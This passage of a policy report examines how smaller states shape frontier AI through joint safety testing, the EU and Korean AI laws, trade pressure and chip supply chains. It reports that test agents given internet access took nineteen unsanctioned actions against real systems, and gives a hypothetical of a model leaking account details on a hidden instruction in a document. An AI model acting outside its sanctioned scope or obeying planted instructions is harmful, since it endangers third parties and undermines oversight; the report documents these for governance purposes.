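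If human reviewers mark 30 of 100 attempts as unsafe, and a model judge passes 12 of those 30 but agrees on everything else, the judge has missed 40% of the unsafe behaviour even though the overall disagreement rate is only 12%. An institute that saves money by using models to mark its tests needs to know how much unsafe behaviour they miss in each language it covers. One of the two judges officially supported only English.

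Seah and colleagues stress that the joint tests were meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The methods improved somewhat. The third exercise used two models as judges because the second had used only one, and annotators recorded more about the quality of each answer. But there is no sign that a developer changed a model because of the joint tests, so the tests do not meet the conditions for influence over developers.

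The United States has had a mixed role. Its standards agency, NIST, published the lessons of the pilot on its website. But the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants in the second exercise, and the report on the third does not mention it. The United States remains a member, and its documents are still influential. Just before it met in Seoul in 2026, the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The guidance builds on a NIST publication, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

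Membership does not guarantee access to models either. Britain coordinated the network, and the United States belonged to it, when the White House made its request in September.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

A country that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in twelve African projects and the network's three exercises by considering who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, money and model access it needed.

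Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from annotating answers to writing tasks. In the third exercise it contributed ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and its staff are among the report's authors. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. By contrast, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and Adan and colleagues classify it as running tests that others had designed.

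They also distinguish between contributing content, such as Kiswahili tasks, and setting the framework, which means deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. Contributing gives a country a say over the content, but setting the framework gives it a say over everybody's results. In the African projects, control over design without control over the infrastructure brought at most partial independence. The sample is small and relies on published documents, which may leave out work behind the scenes. Still, the finding matches the experience of newcomers in Basel, who could comment on drafts but struggled to join technical work without their own data.

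### Five institutes compared

Britain's institute is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Bloomberg, so the other four have less money. They also differ in what they do and how they obtain models.

| Country | Part in the third joint test | Legal position | How it obtains models or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Led the cybersecurity part | No power to compel or penalise developers | Voluntary agreements, often before release |
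| Singapore | Led and ran the part on fraud and leaks | No enforcement powers | Government has undertaken to test frontier models, but developers have no duty to supply them |
| South Korea | Took part and ran its own variation | Institute has no enforcement powers, though Korean law places an evaluation duty on developers | Institute cannot enforce that duty |
| Canada | Took part | No enforcement powers | Developers take part by agreement |
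| Japan | Took part, after helping to lead the second exercise | No enforcement powers | By agreement, plus checks on AI that suppliers sell to the government |

The table may understate Korea's position. Only Korea and France ran their own variations of Singapore's tests, so Korea has shown that it can run an evaluation as well as contribute to one.

Canada is still building its testing capacity. Its 2026 AI strategy promised to expand its institute, and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's national research council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. The expert also thought Canada's voluntary code for developers had little influence because the major frontier companies had not signed it.

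Singapore has mainly published tools and methods, including one of the few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks. Japan uses its purchasing power by requiring suppliers to verify a generative AI system before release and again after a major update.

### What other countries could copy

The software is the easiest part, since Inspect is free and the Playbook explains how Britain uses it. A new institute could start testing open-weight models this year and learn a lot before asking any developer for help.

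Staff are harder to find. Britain has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite paying less than private companies, partly because London has so many AI firms and research groups. Montreal, Toronto and Seoul also have strong researchers, but fewer of them have worked inside a frontier developer. Britain also opened an office in San Francisco in 2024, and a smaller country could do the same with a handful of people.

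An institute's budget can affect the result of even a single test. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that fails to break into a network after an hour may succeed after a day. An institute that can afford only an hour of testing could wrongly reassure its government, which might be worse than having no result.

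Dangerous tests also need good security. The British institute gave some agents internet access to make a hacking test realistic, and a few used it to act against real people and systems. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten test runs. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around the end of September, after restricting internet access and monitoring tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the changes, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with. A country without a comparable agency should probably leave this kind of test to others.

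Britain's early start is its hardest advantage to copy. Its institute approached developers when it had few rivals, whereas a developer today might have ten institutes asking for six weeks with the same unreleased model. Korea or Canada would do better to specialise. Korea, for example, could become the best tester of models working in Korean and offer developers results that neither London nor Washington can produce. To avoid Kenya's position, it should also run those tests on its own computers and propose the scoring rules.

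Partnerships could fill some of the gaps. Britain and Canada announced one in 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and Canadian specialists could in principle join British tests of unreleased models. But if the US government blocks Britain's access to a model, Britain's partners lose access too.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also supply expertise by summarising what scientists know. In 2024 the British institute published the first version of what is now the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sits on the institute's advisory board, chairs the report. It assesses the evidence on advanced AI and its risks but does not recommend particular policies.

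This makes it easier for rival governments to accept, but makes its effect on rules harder to trace. Researchers do use it. Schwab and colleagues cite the 2026 edition when they list the main dangers of general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons and behaviour that resists shutdown. National rules mention these dangers less often than some others. Of the risk-assessment provisions that the researchers collected, 21 each cover fundamental rights and cyber risks, while only 11 each cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. All five loss-of-control provisions that apply before release are from the EU.

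The evidence that the report changes rules is weak. The report may have helped the EU's drafters, who named the same dangers, but they also had many other advisers. The evidence would be stronger if a regulator cited a finding in the report as its reason for a new threshold or test. For a small ministry, the report may be most useful as a substitute for research it could not afford, though that benefit is different from influence over developers.

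### Giving test results consequences

Outside the EU, the evaluation bodies in Schwab and colleagues' sample cannot act on what they find, and the rules around them are also weak. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law, and 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. No evaluation body, including the EU's AI Office, is responsible for monitoring breaches of its own government's prohibitions.

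Giving an institute the power to fine developers or block models could backfire if it relies on voluntary access, since a company has less reason to hand over an unfinished model to someone who may punish it. Britain's AI Security Institute seems to recognise this problem. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help develop practices that could later become formal standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Similarly, India planned its AI incident database so that reporting an incident would carry no threat of a penalty.

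A government can instead keep the testers separate from the enforcers and connect them by law. Schwab and colleagues see this mainly as a question of the institute's mandate, and four changes would go a long way:

- The government decides in advance what result counts as a failure.
- The institute must send any failure to an authority that already has power over the model's users or sellers.
- That authority must announce within a fixed time what it will do, even if the answer is nothing.
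- The institute can publish its findings without the developer's approval, apart from details that would help an attacker.

Suppose Canada's institute finds that a popular model reveals customers' account details whenever a document contains a hidden instruction to do so. At present, the institute can publish the result and tell the developer. Under these rules, it would also have to tell the banking supervisor, which would have 30 days to decide whether banks could keep using the model for customer service. The developer would then have a commercial reason to fix the fault, even without an order from Canada.

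New South Wales already does something similar as a buyer. Its government agencies must use an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system resists shutdown or shows signs of deception. An agency can decline to use a system that does badly, without needing any power over the company that made the model.

Developers might still hesitate to share unreleased models if an institute immediately reported every failure to a supervisor. The institute could reassure them by giving them a fixed period to repair a fault before reporting it, as software security researchers often do. If a developer released the model without repairing the fault, the institute would report it to the supervisor on the day of release.

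## Domestic law and access to the market

A public institute can test only the models that developers agree to hand over. A law can make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but a foreign developer can ignore the law or leave the market. If it complies, it may do so only in that country.

### The Brussels effect

Some laws do change a company's conduct worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because companies often follow EU rules even in countries that never adopted them. Her theory requires a capable regulator and strict rules, and it depends on three facts about the market:

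- The market is large enough that foreign companies want to sell there.
- Leaving would cost a company more than complying.
- The company cannot cheaply offer a different product in each country.

The EU's GDPR met all three conditions. Schwab and colleagues summarise the analyst J. Christoph's argument that companies had to rebuild the systems that collect, store and process personal data. Once they had paid for that, they had no reason to keep a weaker system running for people outside the EU.

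Researchers disagreed early on about whether the EU's AI Act would have the same effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought the effect particularly likely for large American companies whose systems the Act classes as "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* predicted a much weaker effect. Neither forecast has had a proper test, because the EU has postponed many of the high-risk duties.

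The Brussels effect can also work through governments that copy EU law, but few have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru as one that has, and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada abandoned its bill. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which regulators try out their own rules and learn from one another. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act can reduce the global reach of EU policy. For frontier AI, copies of the Act matter less than the conduct of a few developers, because a Peruvian law modelled on the EU's does not by itself change a model trained in California.

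### Can a model differ by country?

Christoph doubts that the AI Act will change developers' conduct outside Europe, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers the minimum. Two levels of paperwork cost little compared with building the model. He makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

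M. V. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself rather than to products built on it. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so she expects companies that sign the code to follow it worldwide.

The law firm Slaughter and May agrees with her about the cost. It says developers will have to make some changes in the model, and that running different models in different places often takes too much computing power. It cites Anthropic as a company that has already made changes globally to comply with EU rules. But it expects some developers to delay or withhold features in Europe, which would leave the rest of the world unaffected.

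Much of this disagreement disappears if the duties are taken one at a time:

| What a rule requires | Can a developer limit it to one country? |
|---|---|
| Risk reports and notices to users | Easily |
| A later release date | Easily, if it makes customers there wait |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Fairly easily, because filters run outside the model |
| Different training data or trained-in refusals | Only by training, testing and running another version |
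| Protection of the trained model against theft | Hardly at all, because a thief needs only one copy |

Christoph is right about the first row and Iradukunda about the last two. The filters are the hard case. If the EU requires a developer to reduce the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer might retrain the model or just add a stricter filter for European users. A regulator that wants a worldwide effect therefore has to check both whether and how a developer complies.

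*The EU's Real AI Leverage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that documenting an evaluation makes its results usable in other countries. A developer that has written a safety report for the EU, for example, can send South Korea a copy with little extra work.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues' mapping shows how rarely other states have used market access to regulate developers. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They used an eight-step test to decide whether each document dealt with general-purpose AI or with risks specific to it. They then divided the documents that passed into provisions and recorded what each provision required, of whom and with what legal force. The provisions covered assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities,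 and reporting serious incidents.

The researchers also recorded when a completed search found nothing, so readers can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody had checked. They found 382 provisions and confirmed 205 absences. An AI model proposed many of the entries, a researcher checked those against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. Nobody on the team read Korean fluently, so they relied on machine translation and expert review for Korea's laws.

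Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and Korea eight. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.

Even the binding provisions seldom apply to the companies that build models. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none places a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Brazil's binding rules include duties on courts that use AI and on people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place evaluation duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July.

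The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its findings count Article 30 of Korea's AI law as such a duty. The abstract is closer to the truth, because Article 30 tells companies to make an effort to have certain AI systems checked and certified, whereas the EU requires developers to test their models.

These counts measure how much a state has written, not how strict its rules are or what happens in practice. The researchers also took much of their framework from EU law, which partly explains why the EU scores best. Still, duties on developers are too scarce for the scoring alone to explain.

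### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for these models. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. Unless the developer proves that its model is an exception, it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer can run these tests itself, because the Act does not require outside testers. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

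Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, contributed to the Code of Practice, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that a company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way. The code's detailed instructions therefore bind only the signatories, and even they do not gain a legal presumption of compliance.

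The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Just before that date, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July. The amendments had mixed effects:

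- They moved many deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
- They made the AI Office the only supervisor where one company provides both the model and the product built on it, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model is an example.
- They banned systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review.

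This record only partly fits Leicht's prediction that EU enforcement will collapse under pressure. The EU postponed duties that affect thousands of ordinary businesses, but it let its powers over a handful of large developers take effect on time and widened some of those powers. But the AI Office has had these powers for only four months, and Iradukunda warns that it has too few resources for its job. The prediction won't be properly tested until the office first orders a large American developer to change a model.

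*EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that Korean industry expects the EU's enforcement of its AI Act to have little extra effect at home, because Korea already applies its own AI law, though companies expanding abroad will need to prepare.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's parliament passed its AI law around the start of 2025, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), this made Korea the first country to set formal safety requirements for high-performance AI. The EU, which is a bloc rather than a single country, had begun applying its own duties five months earlier.

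The law covers three kinds of AI, each with different duties.

**Generative AI.** Companies must tell users that they are dealing with AI. This is the duty that ordinary Koreans are most likely to notice.

High-impact AI systems are those that could greatly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields. CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans, transport and student assessment, among others. Operators of these systems have to manage risks and assess the effects on people.

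South Korea's "high-performance AI" category is meant for frontier models. To qualify, a model must reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, be among the most advanced of its time, and pose a serious enough risk. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the operator of such a model may have to plan for risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

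The third category may have few members. In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in the world met the computing threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily. Outside estimates suggest that developers in both the United States and China had reached it by July 2026, so the other two conditions now matter more. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the threshold because very few models will ever reach it. This objection is weak if the aim is to govern only the frontier, since Korea would then want to cover only a few models. The small penalties are a more serious weakness.

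The law applies to foreign companies if their AI affects users or the market in Korea. A company without an office there must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three thresholds, which the US government's International Trade Administration lists:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
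- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

A representative gives the ministry someone in Seoul to question. The ministry can fine a company for failing to appoint a representative, for not telling users about its use of AI, or for disobeying a corrective order. Each fine is at most 30 million won (about $20,000 at the same exchange rate), according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL. Breaching the duties to manage risks carries no direct fine, so the ministry has to give guidance and then issue an order before it can fine a company.

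The ministry is not yet using even these powers normally. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim reports a grace period of at least one year for investigations, corrective orders and fines, so ordinary enforcement can begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, considers Korea's year of guidance before punishment a useful example for other countries. Praise from a regulated company suggests that the law is easy to comply with, but it is little evidence of whether the law makes anyone safer.

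Companies also remain unsure what the law requires. Lawyer Kang Ji-won said in November that it was still unclear who had which duties, and that victims had no adequate remedy when an AI agent caused an accident by acting on its own (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) had reported similar complaints about high-impact AI in July. Parliament's amendments to promote the industry, which direct public bodies to consider AI products first, took effect that month.

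The law has no channel for reporting serious incidents either. In July the ministry was consulting on a notice for operators of high-performance AI that might close part of this gap. In Korea, such notices specify what a company must document and when it must file, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains. The ministry could therefore add useful detail without a new law from parliament.

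One clause in the Korean law could give foreign developers a commercial reason to comply. IAPP reports that a company using another developer's AI need not take separate measures if that developer has met its obligations. IAPP sees this as relieving most businesses of obligations, but it also means that a Korean hospital or bank saves work by choosing a compliant supplier, and can tell competing suppliers this.

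### Comply, ignore or leave

A developer's choice depends on four amounts:

- V is the yearly profit it would lose by leaving the market.
- L is the yearly cost of complying in that country alone.
- G is the yearly cost of making the same change everywhere.
- E is the expected yearly cost of ignoring the law.

It complies if L or G is less than both V and E. It changes its conduct everywhere only if G is also less than L.

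Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in Korea and keeps 40% as profit, so V is $200 million. No public source gives these figures, so they are assumptions, as are all the costs in the table. Suppose also, for now, that Korea could and would shut out a developer that ignored the law.

| Korea's request | Cost in Korea alone (L), $ million | Cost everywhere (G), $ million | Developer's cheapest response |
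|---|---:|---:|---|
| Send existing safety reports in Korean | 2 | 5 | Comply in Korea |
| Train the model to refuse more questions about weapons | 60 | 20 | Change the model for everyone |
| Wait six months before release | 80 | 3,000 | Release later in Korea |
| Retrain using only approved data | 400 | 900 | Leave Korea |

Only the second request changes the model that people in other countries use. The delay is the most disappointing case because the developer obeys the law and Koreans wait six months for the new model, but people elsewhere are no safer.

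A larger market does not always lead a developer to change all its models. If the developer's EU profit were ten times larger, at $2 billion, and its costs stayed the same, it would retrain rather than leave. But it would make a separate European version for $400 million instead of changing every model for $900 million. In a country where it made $10 million, it would leave rather than spend $20 million on the weapons training, unless other countries asked for the same training.

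Judging by the published thresholds, the smallest foreign companies affected might have about 10 billion won of AI revenue. If all of it came from Korea, a 40% margin would leave $2.6 million, and translated safety reports at $2 million would use up most of that. Ministries that write rules for frontier developers therefore have good reason to exempt small companies from the expensive requirements.

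Korea's actual fines change the result much more. The current maximum is about $20,000, one hundredth of the cost of the cheapest request in the table, so a developer that cared only about fines would pay them rather than comply. In practice it might still comply to protect its reputation, its Korean customers or its relations with the ministry. The American trade agency's description implies that the ministry can order a suspension as well as corrections, but the fine for disobeying an order is no larger than the others, so the order would need some other means of enforcement.

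The EU's fines are much larger. For a developer with an assumed $40 billion in worldwide revenue, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion. Even a 10% chance of the full fine has an expected cost of $120 million, enough to make the weapons training the cheaper choice.

A state also has to consider what it would lose if the developer left. Once its hospitals and ministries use a model, switching it off may hurt the country more than the company. A government can limit that harm by making sure its public services can change suppliers.

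### Canada's digital services tax

The United States can make enforcement expensive for the other state, as the tariff did in the earlier example. Canada's digital services tax is the clearest real case. It was a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and it applied back to 2022. Most of the money would have come from American companies, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025.

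On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax and promised to announce a new tariff within a week. On 29 June Canada said it would cancel the tax, and the talks resumed.

Canada's parliamentary budget officer had estimated that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year, so a tariff that reduced those exports by just 1% would cost exporters over C$5 billion in sales. Lost sales are not the same as lost income, but the gap was wide enough to explain why Canada dropped the tax so quickly.

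The American threat was credible because Washington had almost nothing to lose by leaving the talks. It was also well timed, because the first payment was not yet due. No money had changed hands, so cancelling the tax was still simple.

Canada's concession did not settle the trade dispute. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. In return for giving up the tax, Canada had received only a resumption of negotiations, with no written promise about tariffs. A government that decides to abandon a rule should at least ask for something specific in exchange.

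Retaliation is not automatic, however. Britain has a similar tax of 2% and kept it when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. The outcome in each case seems to have depended as much on the rest of the negotiation as on the tax.

### Korea's platform bills

Korea came under pressure before it had passed a law. Its lawmakers had proposed bills to limit the power of the largest online platforms, and these would have affected Google and Apple as well as Korean companies. American politicians and technology companies argued that the bills singled out American businesses and would benefit their Chinese rivals.

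Washington could link this dispute to a much larger trade deal. In July 2025 Korea agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for a general tariff of 15% instead of the threatened 25%, and it needed the same reduction for its cars. When the two governments published the details in November, Korea also promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The text specifically mentioned online platform regulation.

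This threat placed little burden on the United States because it did not have to punish anyone. Few legislators will fight for a platform bill if car workers could lose their jobs over it, and if the bill never passes, there is no law to repeal. The exact effect of the pressure is hard to determine because the bills also had opponents in Korea. But it did produce a written promise, which Washington can cite against future bills.

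The AI law survived the same period. In October, CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, told the ministry it had serious concerns about the draft decree, including its rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. The law still took effect on time in January, although with small fines and a long grace period. American pressure may have contributed to this leniency, but the ministry also wanted to help Korean AI companies grow and publicly favoured minimum regulation.

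Stronger enforcement could reopen the argument. No Korean developer has trained a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold for the duties on high-performance AI, so those duties can currently apply only to foreign companies. An American negotiator could call that discrimination, even though the law treats Korean and foreign developers alike. Korea's best reply is that California uses the same threshold.

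## Chips, energy and the risk of being cut off

A country with a small market may still supply something that every frontier developer needs. Developers train large models on specialised chips called accelerators, whose makers depend on memory from Korea, machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan. Data centres also need land and a lot of electricity. Governments might be able to trade these inputs for a say in the rules. Their chances depend on how hard each input is to replace, who can decide to withhold it, and how much withholding it would hurt the supplier.

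### Memory from Korea

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in an accelerator and supply it with data. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, puts shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron. The two Korean companies therefore had about 83%. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, but it makes little difference to the Korean government which of them leads.

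If both Korean companies stopped selling, Micron would have to grow more than fivefold to fill the gap. That would probably take several years, since a new memory factory usually takes at least two years to build and equip. SK hynix told investors that rivals could not copy its advantages quickly. Any market leader has reason to say this, and Samsung gained 12 percentage points of market share in a single quarter. But Samsung is also Korean, so its gain doesn't show that a supplier outside Korea could catch up quickly.

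An embargo would also be expensive for Korea. Bernstein estimates that the two companies together sold about $16.3 billion of HBM in the third quarter, or nearly $180 million a day. They could recover some of the lost sales by making ordinary memory instead, but the damage to their reputation would last longer. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers and had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter. An embargo would give those customers a strong reason to pay for Micron's expansion.

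The Korean government can restrict exports, but the companies choose their customers and have already committed much of their output. Long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all purchases of DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM (박, 2026, in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가*). To use HBM as a threat, the government would have to make two of the country's most important companies break their commitments in the best market they have ever had.

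### Machines from the Netherlands

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. No other input to chipmaking depends so heavily on one company. ASML took about two decades to get from early research to machines ready for mass production, so a competitor would probably need many years.

A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would work slowly, because chipmakers would keep the machines they already have. It would also damage chipmakers in Taiwan and Korea before it affected the developers in California it was meant to influence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that factories in Taiwan make 92% of leading-edge logic chips.

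The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but it does not have final control over them. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict China's access to ASML's older immersion DUV machines and to support for machines that Chinese factories already own. It would give allies 150 days to align their own export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

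The Dutch have objected for months to US plans to curb ASML's exports. By late June, cabinet members had made two trips to Washington in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government called the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Parliament then wrote directly to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

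These protests may have slowed the bill, which had not become law by early December. But the Netherlands is still struggling to keep control of ASML's exports, even though it has a monopoly on a machine the whole industry needs. It would have even less chance of using ASML to change how an American company trains its models.

### Materials from Japan

Japan's strength in the chip supply chain is spread over many products. Five companies make about 90% of the world's silicon wafers, the discs on which factories build chips. Two of them, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese, and the others are based in Taiwan, Germany and Korea. Japanese companies are also important suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes.

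Japan has already tried restricting such materials. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it began to require individual licences for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to Korea. Japan cited security concerns, but Korea considered the move retaliation. Korean factories kept running, and the Korean government paid for work on local substitutes. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new Korean president proposed a compensation plan that did not require Japanese companies to pay.

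Japan may therefore have gained something, though a change of government in Seoul is at least as good an explanation. By then, some of Japan's best customers had spent almost four years looking for other suppliers. The decision is also mostly up to private companies, which would lose those customers for good if the substitutes worked.

### Energy and sites in Canada and the Gulf

No country dominates the supply of electricity or land for data centres. A developer that dislikes the terms in Alberta or Abu Dhabi can look at Texas or Norway, and switching would mainly delay its project. A state therefore has little leverage if it threatens to withhold energy, but it can reasonably offer energy as part of a deal. Energy helped the United Arab Emirates win its chip deal and, according to Chatham House, access to advanced models.

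Once a data centre is running, its owner can't move it, so the host government could raise taxes or threaten the power supply. But the owner will need new accelerators every few years, and one American company supplies about 86% of them, so a host that mistreats the owner may not get the next shipment.

| Input | Supplier's share | Time to replace | Who decides | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
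| High-bandwidth memory (Korea) | About 83% of revenue | Probably several years | Two companies, though the state can restrict exports | Up to $180 million a day in sales, then lost customers |
| EUV machines (Netherlands) | 100% | Probably many years | The Dutch state, under heavy American pressure | Most of ASML's advanced business, and retaliation |
| Wafers and photoresists (Japan) | Two of the five firms with 90% of wafers | Differs by product | Companies, though the state can require licences | Customers develop substitutes |
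| Electricity and sites (Canada, the Gulf) | No dominant supplier | Short before construction, longer afterwards | Governments approve sites, but foreign firms often control the chips | Lost investment |

The replacement times are rough judgements, since they depend on how much customers would be willing to spend in an emergency.

### What suppliers have asked for in return

None of the best-documented deals links the supply of AI inputs, such as chips or energy, to a safety rule. The Emirates asked for chips and access. Korea's trade deal with the United States concerned tariffs and investment, and the Dutch have asked to keep selling to China.

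G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, has made the offer that comes closest to a safety condition. In June 2026 it proposed to give continuous, verifiable information on where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, in order to reassure Washington about American technology (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*). A similar system might one day help to check that nobody is using a data centre for a forbidden training run, but G42 did not offer it for that purpose.

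Researchers have proposed linking the chip supply chain to international AI rules more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which inspectors would track AI chips through the supply chain, with HBM production and EUV machines among the best places to start. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment only into places likely to comply with a future verification regime. Under either plan, Korea and the Netherlands would matter a great deal because inspectors would need access to their factories or sales records. But their importance would come from an agreement that the frontier states had already accepted, or at least tolerated.

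### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The main American supply-chain grouping, Pax Silica, asks something different of its members. The US State Department launched it in December 2025, and it now includes 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). In the founding declaration, members recognised the importance of coordinating how they enforce their rules to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They also said they would try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology (NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*).

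This replaced a stricter system for allies. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for chip imports, with Korea and Canada in the top tier and Poland and Switzerland in the middle one, which limited what they could buy. Washington rescinded that rule in May 2025, and as of March 2026 it had attached no licensing requirements to Pax Silica, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Allies can now get chips more easily, but a promise to "endeavor" does not protect them if Washington changes its policy again.

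In June 2026, 35 economies signed a further statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment", and contains no safety condition. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation, which slightly overstates the text, since it does not rule out strict laws. An American negotiator could still quote the statement against a signatory that passed a strict law.

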